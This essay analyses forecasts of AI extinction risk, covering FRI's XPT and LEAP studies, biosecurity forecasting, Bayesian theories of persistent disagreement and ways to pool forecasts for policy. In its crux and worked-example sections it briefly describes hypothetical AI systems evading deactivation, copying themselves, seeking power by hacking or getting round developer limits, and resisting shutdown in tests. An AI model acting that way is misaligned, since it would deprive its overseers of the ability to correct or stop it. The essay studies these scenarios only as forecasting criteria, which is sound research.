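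The post also quotes the question FRI had used to measure how likely each scenario was. FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Someone who expects AI to land exactly between two scenarios might predict that the panel will split evenly. An answer of 50% would then be a forecast of a divided panel, not a 50% chance of either scenario. FRI revised both its report and its post, according to an update in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The error concerns the chance of each scenario, so it does not undermine the forecasts of catastrophe within the scenarios.

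The ninth wave does give both groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one in four chance of coming by 2031, which implies an overall chance by that date of about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

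Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about AI causing serious harm. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe, 800 million deaths, is 16 million times the lower threshold of 50 deaths. Agreement at the lower threshold fits the 2023 study, in which the two sides gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years but very different chances of existential catastrophe by 2100.

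### Biological risk as a contrast

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked experts and superforecasters about the danger that AI might help someone cause an epidemic. For its study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI passed various tests or if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

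The experts' median forecast started at 0.3% and rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at solving problems with laboratory experiments. In its summary, FRI describes the generalists' results as similar but does not give their medians. In another exercise, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, six experts and five superforecasters reviewed an estimate of deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. The two groups' medians were also similar, though everyone was very uncertain.

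The median expert thought safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added, or 0.85 of 0.95 percentage points. The median forecast was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. By the averaging rule, someone who put the risk at 0.3%, and would raise it to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, could give that event at most a 20% chance, so it should have surprised them.

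A later FRI survey offers a rough check on whether people update as they say they will. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents were asked to predict a trial that FRI learned of in August 2025, so they answered months after the o3 result. Their median forecast of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though an outbreak could now also qualify by causing $1 trillion of damage. These were different people from the earlier panel, and some may have thought that safeguards were improving or may not have known about o3. But if the earlier panel's answers were a good guide to how such people update, the later figure should have been higher. The 2023 cruxes also rely on people's statements about how they would update.

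The trial itself tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from mid-2025. The table shows the share who completed all three core tasks, with the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
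|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so AI gave no clear benefit, though nearly everyone had expected one. Superforecasters' predictions were the closest, followed by those of biosecurity experts and then virologists. Specialists had been closer on the XPT's AI benchmarks, where AI did better than expected. In this study AI did worse than expected, which favored the group that predicted smaller effects. Neither result is enough to show which group is more accurate in general, and the differences between the forecasting groups in this study were not statistically significant.

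Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of forecasts also narrowed notably, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign that the new information built consensus.

The XPT was designed to produce this sort of convergence but did not. The trial gave forecasters a common result that none of them could dispute by appealing to a different theory. They had also said beforehand how various results would affect their forecasts. But seeing everyone else's numbers could have brought their estimates closer together without the trial, and FRI did not separate the two effects. It could have shown half of the forecasters only the trial's results and the other half only the forecasts.

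The study also shows that a well-chosen crux can shift forecasts on a smaller question. When forecasters were asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it, their median forecast of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. At a 50% success rate with AI, it rose to 1.3%. Everyone can check such a result within a year or two. An equally convincing demonstration for extinction might require an AI to do something close to what people fear.

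### Eight of the 2023 cruxes, judged in October 2026

The 2023 study's questions run to 2030, so events that have not happened yet may still happen. The judgements below are unofficial. Rosenberg and colleagues left many of these decisions to panels, often of researchers at Open Philanthropy, and some questions depend on a survey or contest that won't take place until 2030.

**Required testing in the US.** The condition is that "the US government implements regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". It has not been met. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was a strong intervention, but it restricted who could use the models after their release and did not require testing before deployment.

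The directive supports both the skeptics' view in the 2023 debate that governments will respond when AI looks dangerous and the concerned group's reply that they tend to respond late. Just before it was issued, the median expert and the median superforecaster on LEAP's panel both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute does not count the directive towards that question either, because the models had already been released.

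**An evaluator's finding of autonomy.** The best shared crux of 2023 requires METR or a similar project to conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR's time horizons do not meet this condition, because a model could do a day's programming without being able to evade deactivation.

The detailed criteria require an evaluator to find all three abilities, in real conditions or in tests that closely resemble them. The evaluator may use its own standard of what counts as effective, and if evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe. An incident in which an AI showed only one or two of the abilities would at most arguably meet the criteria, and only if an evaluator concluded that the AI had all three.

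Even a clear yes would not narrow the disagreement between every pair of opponents. Riley, from the concerned group, would go from 30% to 35%, and the skeptic Flint from 1.1% to 1.3%. Riley's odds, now about 39 times Flint's, would then be about 41 times as high. If 2030 passes without the finding, Riley's estimate would fall to about 24% and the ratio of their odds to 28. This pair gains more from the question than most, because Riley thought the finding more likely than not and Flint gave it a 1% chance.

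The question on **shutdown after power-seeking** is whether developers will try "to disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" after it seeks power. The system must have cost at least $10 million. Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public does not count, because the model still runs inside the company.

The condition is otherwise easy to meet. The list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking, taking large amounts of computing power without permission, and trying to get round limits set by developers. One instance is enough, even if it does no damage. The condition would be met if the developer then shut the system down for good. A temporary pause is only arguably enough, because the developer keeps the model and may start it again. The condition is a poor measure of danger because a careful company that shuts down a system at the first small sign of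 trouble would produce the same answer as one that barely regained control.

**A famous problem in mathematics.** An AI has to be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems, or one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. "Responsible" means that a panel at Open Philanthropy judges that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI. An AI company's claim can at most arguably meet this condition until mathematicians have checked the proof and the panel has ruled.

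LEAP's second wave asked a broader question than the 2023 one, also counting AI that substantially assists in solving a Millennium problem. A solution by a mathematician who used AI to check cases or find references might therefore count under the LEAP question but not the 2023 one. A solution would do little to settle the argument about extinction, since the median skeptic in 2023 said it would not change their forecast.

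The crux about a large disaster caused by AI requires more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. No event appears to have met this threshold. In June 2026 LEAP's forecasters still treated an event with only 50 deaths as a future possibility, which rules out one with 10,000 having already happened. LEAP's damage threshold is ten times higher, so the forecasters' answers are weaker evidence about whether the crux's damage threshold has been met.

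The 2023 study's longer version of the question, which required two disasters, specified what would count. Drones in Ukraine did not count, because similar violence was possible without AI. A terrorist who used AI to build a much deadlier biological weapon would count. A fall in share prices would not count as damage. LEAP's panelists most often expected their smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. An accident caused by such errors could pass the threshold without any AI having sought power, so it might alarm people more about AI's reliability than about its goals.

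**Forecasting better than superforecasters.** The study proposed a contest in 2030 between an AI and the median of a team of ten superforecasters, on 100 questions. Half of the questions would be on subjects such as the price of oil, where past frequencies can be calculated from long records, and the rest would be on subjects without such records. Earlier results can't establish who would win, but AI was behind in the nearest comparison, FRI's forecasting benchmark. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on it in October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

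An AI system's rank in a forecasting competition depends on which entrants are counted. In a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, a system built on one of Anthropic's Claude models came 33rd of 1,130 entrants. Only 54 entrants had forecast on most of the questions, and it was also 33rd among those, in the lower half. FRI's fifth LEAP wave asked when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, and its summary described the superforecasters as bullish. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the full report is more cautious. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

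**Superforecasters changing their minds.** This was the skeptics' best crux. It will be met if the median XPT superforecaster puts the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more when FRI asks again in 2030. LEAP shows that superforecasters expect more of AI than they did a year earlier, but their odds would have to rise about 14-fold to go from 0.38% to 5%. Shorter timelines alone would probably not be enough, since assuming AGI by 2070 raised their estimate only to 1%.

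The question about alignment researchers changing their minds would resolve yes only if at least three of the five researchers named in 2023 said their estimates of the risk had halved. LEAP cannot settle this, because the median of its 277 experts could fall without any of the five changing their estimates. The question also gives no starting estimates for the researchers, so the answer depends on how much each of them says their own estimate has changed. A fall from 2% to 1% would count, but a fall from 40% to 25% would not, even though that researcher would be much less worried.

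## Why informed forecasters can fail to converge

Superforecasters on FRI's panel now expect nearly as much from AI as the experts do, but the two groups' forecasts of extinction may still not converge as more news arrives. Results in probability theory guarantee agreement between informed people only under certain conditions, which the XPT and the 2023 study probably did not meet.

### Aumann's theorem

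In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who update by Bayes' rule must agree on a probability if they have a common prior and their current probabilities, or posteriors, are common knowledge. A common prior means that they would give the same probability if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Each must also know that the other is rational.

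They don't have to share their evidence, because the numbers are enough. Suppose Nadia and Leo both start with a 10% chance that a bridge is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 9. Nadia finds a crack that is nine times as likely in an unsafe bridge as in a safe one, so she goes to even odds, or 50%. Leo runs a load test and gets a result that is a third as likely in an unsafe bridge, so he goes to 1 to 27, or 3.6%. They then tell each other only their percentages. Since each knows where the other started, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two findings are independent, the combined odds are

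1/9 × 9 × 1/3 = 1/3

and both now say 25%, though neither has mentioned a crack or a load test. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a paper that Econlib excerpts, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

Now suppose Nadia's initial estimate was 20% and Leo's was 0.1%, and neither has inspected the bridge. When they exchange estimates, each learns what the other initially believed but nothing about the bridge, so neither has a reason to revise their estimate.

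*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives two reasons to doubt that Aumann's agreement theorem applies to real disputes. Identical priors are a questionable assumption, and it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. Both problems probably affected the XPT. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, even after arguing with them in shared teams, so the participants' estimates were not common knowledge.

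The 2023 study came closer to common knowledge, because opponents summarised each other's views during their calls. The two sides' median odds still differed by a factor of 210 at the end. If the participants were reasoning as Aumann's theorem requires, their priors must have differed. Alternatively, they may not have regarded each other as equally good judges of the evidence, in which case a skeptic would have learned little about the risk from an opponent's estimate of 20%.

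### Can shared evidence make up for different priors?

Economists often defend the common prior by arguing that people who start with different beliefs should end up with the same ones if they see the same evidence for long enough. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a version of this in 1962. Their theorem concerns two people with different priors and the same information, which, as QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* points out, reverses Aumann's assumption of a shared prior and different information. If neither person rules out anything the other considers possible, and both watch the same data forever, each can be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will merge.

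QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts by giving heads an 11% chance and the other 89%. After 600 flips, their estimates of the chance of heads on the next flip are about 63.5% and 64.7%. (For a coin with a fixed bias, this convergence follows from a different theorem, but the process is the same.) But they still differ by 23 percentage points on the probability of some event in the coin's long-run behaviour. That gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips, so reducing it to five points would take almost 14,000 flips.

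Nobody can observe 14,000 planets that have built powerful AI. Forecasters can watch related events, such as tests of AI systems and government responses, but few informative ones may occur before the question resolves, and the theorem does not guarantee convergence by any particular time. It also fails for anyone whose forecast is exactly zero, which may have been true of a few superforecasters in the XPT.

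Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that the theorem shows less than people often suppose. Rationality does not require two people to agree on what is possible. Even when they do agree, the theorem shows only that each will be certain their opinions will merge, and does not guarantee that they will. Nielsen and Stewart also prove that, under a weaker condition, a person must be certain of one of two outcomes, consensus or polarisation.

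### Ten-to-one evidence

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%, which is about as far apart as the two groups were in 2023. Suppose also that they agree certain signs are each ten times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each sign they see then multiplies both forecasters' odds by ten, provided it is independent of the earlier signs.

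| Signs seen | Concerned | Skeptical | Gap in points | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 | 250 |
| 1 | 71.4% | 1.0% | 70.4 | 250 |
| 2 | 96.2% | 9.1% | 87.1 | 250 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 50.0% | 49.6 | 250 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 90.9% | 9.0 | 250 |
| 5 | 99.996% | 99.01% | 1.0 | 250 |

The two people interpret every sign in the same way, so the ratio of their odds never changes. But after two signs the gap between them in percentage points is more than four times what it was, and an onlooker might wrongly conclude that the evidence is driving them apart. The disagreement ends only because both are approaching certainty, where even a 250-fold difference in odds comes to one percentage point.

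The same thing happens in reverse if the signs don't appear. Suppose each of five signs has a 50% chance of appearing by a given date if catastrophe is coming, and a 5% chance if it is not. Each sign that fails to appear cuts both forecasters' odds by almost half. After all five fail to appear, the concerned forecaster is at 1% and the skeptic at 0.004%. They are again about one percentage point apart, and the ratio of their odds is still 250.

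All this assumes they agree about what the sign means. Suppose the sign is an AI resisting shutdown in a test. The concerned forecaster still thinks this is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The skeptic thinks early scares make people act in time, and so considers it half as likely if catastrophe is coming. If both follow Bayes' rule, one sign moves them to 71% and 0.05%, and the ratio of their odds grows from 250 to 5,000. After five such signs they are at 99.996% and 0.003%, and the ratio is about 800 million.

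Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence pushes two people further apart in this way exactly when the person with the lower forecast takes it as evidence against the event and the other takes it as evidence for the event. In their example, two polling experts give a party a 42% and a 58% chance of winning an election. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the party has picked its weaker candidate and the other party its stronger one, and lowers the forecast to 33%. The second thinks the party has picked the strongest candidate in the race, and raises the forecast to 67%. The two experts have the same information, and neither has made a mistake.

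### When people are unsure how to read the evidence

More evidence need not settle what a sign means or whether catastrophe is coming. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that disagreement can persist even when people start with very little doubt about how to read the evidence.

This example roughly illustrates the argument. Suppose a laboratory runs the same safety test on thousands of AI systems. Nadia expects alarms in 70% of tests if AI is dangerous and in 30% if it is not. Leo expects 75% and 25%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the test has nothing to do with danger, in which case any rate of alarms is possible. The alarm rate settles at 70%. Nadia concludes that AI is dangerous. Leo sees that the rate fits neither of his expectations, decides that the test was uninformative, and returns to his original forecast.

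Before the tests began, each person was almost certain of learning the truth and almost certain that the other would not. If they started at one-third and two-thirds, they end at least about a third apart, even if their initial doubts about the test were smaller. Someone who ignored those doubts would predict full agreement.

Whether disagreement persists depends on how people treat results far from what they expected. In one family of models, disagreement can survive if the probability people assign to such results falls off slowly as the results become more extreme, but not if it falls off as quickly as in a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time and then separate as they begin to draw on finer details of the data.

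One example is a search for a covert nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue in every part of the country would suggest that the detectors were faulty. AI safety tests could have the same problem. A skeptic might take one convincing case of an AI resisting shutdown seriously, but if every system resisted shutdown in every laboratory, the skeptic might decide that the test produced that result too easily.

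Nadia and Leo now both expect alarms in 70% of future tests, but people can agree about what they will observe without agreeing about what causes it. The XPT had much the same pattern. Its participants largely agreed about AI progress over the next few years, but their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold.

### Five explanations compared

The theory shows that reasonable people can keep disagreeing, but it doesn't explain why these forecasters did. There are at least five possible explanations, and they make different predictions.

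| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Weak evidence | Nobody on either side moves far until better evidence arrives |
| Different priors | News multiplies both sides' odds by similar factors, and the sides also disagree about other risks |
| Different readings of the same evidence | One event moves people by different factors, or in opposite directions |
| Reliance on trusted peers | People follow their own side, so its forecasts cluster together |
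| Motives other than accuracy | People hold on to extreme views most where nobody can soon prove them wrong |

Weak evidence is consistent with the small changes in forecasts in both studies, the low value of the questions about 2030, and the way biosecurity forecasts drew closer together after forecasters saw a laboratory trial and other people's numbers. But it can't explain why the AI forecasters were so far apart to begin with. People with the same prior and hardly any evidence would start close together and stay there.

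Even a strong argument won't change the forecast of someone who has already taken it into account. The 2023 skeptics had spent months debating AI in the XPT, so the small changes in their forecasts are evidence that the study gave them little that was both new and persuasive. Those small changes don't show whether the arguments they already knew were strong or weak.

The case for **different priors**, meaning different beliefs before seeing the evidence, rests mainly on risks other than AI. Superforecasters and specialists differed by almost the same factor on extinction from nuclear war, and people who gave high forecasts for one danger tended to give high forecasts for others. One objection is that in the 2023 study, the concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter while the skeptics' rose by a fifth. If both groups had interpreted the same news in the same way, their odds should have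 moved in the same direction. This objection is weak because the skeptics' change was small enough to be noise. A bigger problem is that nobody can check the explanation directly, because nobody recorded what these people believed before they first heard about AI.

The 2023 study has direct evidence of **different readings**, because it asked both groups how they would respond to the same events. If alignment were solved in theory, the concerned group's median odds would fall by a factor of about 16, while the skeptics' would stay the same. If an evaluator found that AI could evade shutdown, the skeptics' median odds would rise tenfold, with no change in the concerned group's.

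People on the same side also interpret events differently, as Vincent and Stella did with very fast economic growth. Such differences spread out the forecasts within a group. They produce a gap between two groups only if they correlate with group membership, as when one group assumes survival by default and the other assumes disaster. The beliefs about causes that divided the podcast guests in *Why They Disagree* would also correlate with group membership.

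Different readings of the evidence are also hard to separate from different priors, because a view about what a sign would mean is itself a prior belief. Acemoglu's two learners start with different views of the danger and slightly different views of the test. If they stayed certain about how the test works, neither difference alone would keep them from converging.

**Reliance on trusted peers** is one explanation the evidence supports. The questions that mattered most to each group were about whether its own allies would change their minds. Deferring to informed people is often sensible, but it can lead to counting the same evidence more than once. If five colleagues each doubled their odds after reading the same essay, someone who treats them as independent sources will double their own odds five times, a 32-fold increase, when they should double them only once.

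The participants don't seem to have followed their peers closely, though, because forecasts varied widely within each side. The odds differed by a factor of about 50 within the concerned group, and by far more among the skeptics. Trust in peers may still have kept people from switching sides.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants in the XPT searched for evidence that confirmed their views, which would mean they were partly driven by motives other than accuracy. The most worried participants' extreme long-run forecasts fit this explanation, as do FRI's payments, which could directly reward accuracy only on questions up to 2030.

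Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* would treat the disagreement as a reason for suspicion, because on the theory it summarises, honest people who respect each other's judgment cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. But the theory assumes a common prior, and without one the disagreement is much less suspicious. Nielsen and Stewart make a similar point about a 1979 experiment in which people for and against the death penalty read the same conflicting studies and each side became more convinced of its view. Bayes' rule can produce this result if the two sides interpret the studies differently, although two psychologists commenting on the experiment thought that no sound method of weighing evidence could.

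The gap between the two groups' forecasts doesn't show that motives caused it, and the 2023 study contains little other evidence that they did. More than half of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and FRI published their reasons under aliases, which made it easier to admit a change of mind.

Different priors and different readings of the evidence best explain the size of the gap, and a lack of new, shared evidence best explains why it persisted. Trust in peers and a tendency to look for confirming evidence may also have widened the gap, but neither study measured by how much.

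### An audience with less to unlearn

If arguments change the minds only of people who have not already taken them into account, newcomers to the subject should change their views more than veterans. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides data on this. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

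About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares calculated averages using the midpoint of each range. After the event, they also asked respondents how much they had known about the subject before that day.

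| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

(The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

The size of the shift fell steadily with familiarity (a rank correlation of −0.38, p < 0.001), but even people who already knew a great deal moved up by three points on average. The self-described experts were the only group in which nobody moved up. Two of the ten moved down, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models trained on human writing could be easier to align, but two people are too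 few to test this.

The study has no control group, and one of its two authors gave the talk. People who had just listened to an hour of warnings may have felt expected to give a higher number, and those who knew least may have felt this most. The audience was also unusual. Its average estimate was 50.5% before the talk. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question without the assumption about companies, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. People reported their familiarity only after the talk, so some may also have based their answer on how much of the talk was new to them.

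With those reservations, the pattern fits the idea that people gradually run out of new arguments to consider. The 2023 skeptics had spent up to 80 hours on the subject, so their small shift fits the experienced end of the range. It was also larger than it looks in percentage points. The Harvard audience's average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, while the median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, which multiplies them by 1.2. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, but a shift of six points near 50% and one of a fiftieth of a point near zero can reflect similarly strong arguments.

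When two groups' odds differ by a factor of 200, an argument that multiplies the skeptics' odds by 1.3 barely narrows the gap. Closing it would take about 20 such arguments, all independent and all raising only the skeptics' odds.

### The strength of the evidence

Forecasters can share strong evidence and still disagree, so their failure to converge doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence about AI extinction is poor. In the worked example, three signs multiply both forecasters' odds by a thousand but leave them further apart in percentage points than when they began. The ratio of their odds is the same as it was at the start, so it can't be used to tell how much evidence they share.

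Scientists also fail to converge on questions with far better data. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. Some of those whose beliefs had not shifted said this was because they had strong evidence for their original hypothesis.

The two studies do make it unlikely that, by 2023, one side had simply missed decisive evidence that both sides would read in the same way. If decisive evidence existed, one side had probably seen it without recognising it as decisive. A skeptic at 0.12% would need evidence that multiplied their odds by about 210 to reach 20%, or slightly more than two of the tenfold signs. The whole study moved the median skeptic by a factor of 1.2. Nothing the skeptics offered came close to bringing the concerned group down to their level.

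Even if the XPT's two groups had converged, that would not have shown that the evidence was good. They came fairly close to agreeing on when an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and both predicted dates that were years too late.

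## What a decision-maker can do with forecasts this far apart

An official who sets a budget for AI safety has to choose one course of action, even if advisers offer two probabilities. The official could combine the forecasts, but the result can vary widely depending on the method.

### Two ways to combine the forecasts

The 2023 study ended with medians of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. Their ordinary average is about 10%. The other common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. The odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012, so

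√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

which is a probability of about 1.7%. The first answer is six times the second. For the XPT's medians of 3% and 0.38%, the two rules give 1.7% and 1.1%, so the choice matters much less when the gap is smaller.

The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average. In its example, someone hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct probability.

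The case for the geometric rule is stronger when each person holds part of the evidence. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin and then each watch a different 100 tosses. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. Averaging their beliefs about the coin's bias gives two peaks, one near 70% and one near 30%, even though the 200 tosses together point to a fair coin. Geometric pooling gives a single peak at 50%, which is the right place, but the pooled belief is only as strong as if someone had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, half the evidence the two people have.

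When two people start with different priors, geometric pooling blends those priors along with their evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that someone may want only the other person's evidence. Blending the priors is a serious problem here because different priors are among the best explanations of the gap, so an official who pools 20% and 0.12% may mostly be averaging two sets of assumptions.

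The rules also differ in how new evidence changes the pooled forecast. Suppose both sides see a sign that they agree is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The geometric pool rises from 1.7% to 14.8%, whether the official updates the pooled figure or pools the updated forecasts. With the ordinary average, updating the pooled 10% gives 53%, but averaging the updated forecasts gives 36%. The official can remove this inconsistency by giving the concerned side more weight when averaging the updated forecasts, because that side had thought the sign more likely.

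Neither rule tells the official how much to trust each side to begin with:

| Weight on the skeptics | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Three-quarters | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| Nine-tenths | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Equal weights aren't necessarily fair here, because FRI recruited 11 people from each extreme. The geometric rule is also very sensitive to tiny forecasts. If the skeptics had said 0.012%, the average would still be about 10%, but the geometric result would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%. This sensitivity is a weakness if forecasters can't reliably tell a probability of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

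The ordinary average has the opposite weakness, because the higher forecast dominates it. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6% and argues that ordinary averages are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to present 10% as a typical opinion. But an official who thinks there is an even chance that the concerned group is right still faces a risk of about 10%.

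### Should the numbers guide policy at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use these probabilities, pooled or otherwise. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to work from a reliable theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of AI development and government. The third is personal judgment, and in the XPT the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

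In their view, a good track record can't justify those judgments, because scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only very slightly. To be 95% sure that F would score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

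That result depends on the mixture of questions. Suppose we asked only about independent events with a true chance of one in a million. G would give each one 1%. If G were right, there would be only a 0.7% chance that none of 500 such events happened, so G's forecasts would look very poor after 500 had failed to happen. Researchers could therefore detect the exaggeration with a suitable set of questions. They still could not show that skill on those questions carries over to AI extinction, which matters more to the argument.

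Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that banned the open release of AI models would burden particular companies and users, and would owe them a stronger justification than a forecaster's intuition. They oppose restricting AI development and favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They still think forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects can be useful.

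One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk is high. This objection is fair, because judging policies only by whether they help in a safe world would rule out any policy whose main benefit is preventing extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that if officials use any of these figures, they should prefer those from forecasting experts, because domain experts have predicted less well in past research. The XPT's results up to mid-2025, published after their essay, don't support that preference, since the domain experts did about as well as the superforecasters overall and better on AI.

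In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger observes that participants in congressional hearings and policy workshops assume the risks are large enough to matter but rarely state a probability. With published forecasts as a common starting point, someone can say they are much more worried than the superforecasters and explain what they think the superforecasters missed. He compares the published forecasts to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected predictions of US economic growth, unemployment and inflation since the 1960s.

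The comparison gives decision-makers more reason to track how opinion changes than to trust the level of any forecast. Economists soon learn whether an inflation forecast was right, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. Karger sees less evidence so far that crowdsourced forecasts are useful to governments. He says policymakers can't easily rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and find it easier to use analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a decision. He and the two critics agree that officials need reasons as well as numbers, but differ over whether a stated guess is better than an unstated one. A stated guess is usually better, provided that officials see the whole range of forecasts, because other people can challenge it.

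Even an accurate forecast could mislead an official about what to do. Another commenter on the essay noted that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and that a single probability of doom doesn't specify how it assumes people will respond. Several of the 2023 skeptics gave low forecasts partly because they expected society to respond to dangerous AI, so a government that did nothing because of a 0.12% forecast would remove one of the reasons the forecast was low.

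Scott Alexander, a private reader who lowered his own estimate after the XPT, asked whether he was obliged to accept the forecasters' figures. He could consider what the experts think and then report whatever probability still seemed right to him. Or he could defer to them, as he wishes people who reject expert opinion on vaccines would. One compromise he considered was to act on the experts' view but keep stating his own, so that people who consult him don't count the experts twice. This is useful advice for an official's advisers too, because if they have all moved towards the same published median, their agreement gives the official very little information.

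### A policy question that the forecasts can sometimes answer

Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, used the XPT's forecasts in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) to ask whether the benefits of faster science are worth the danger. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner.

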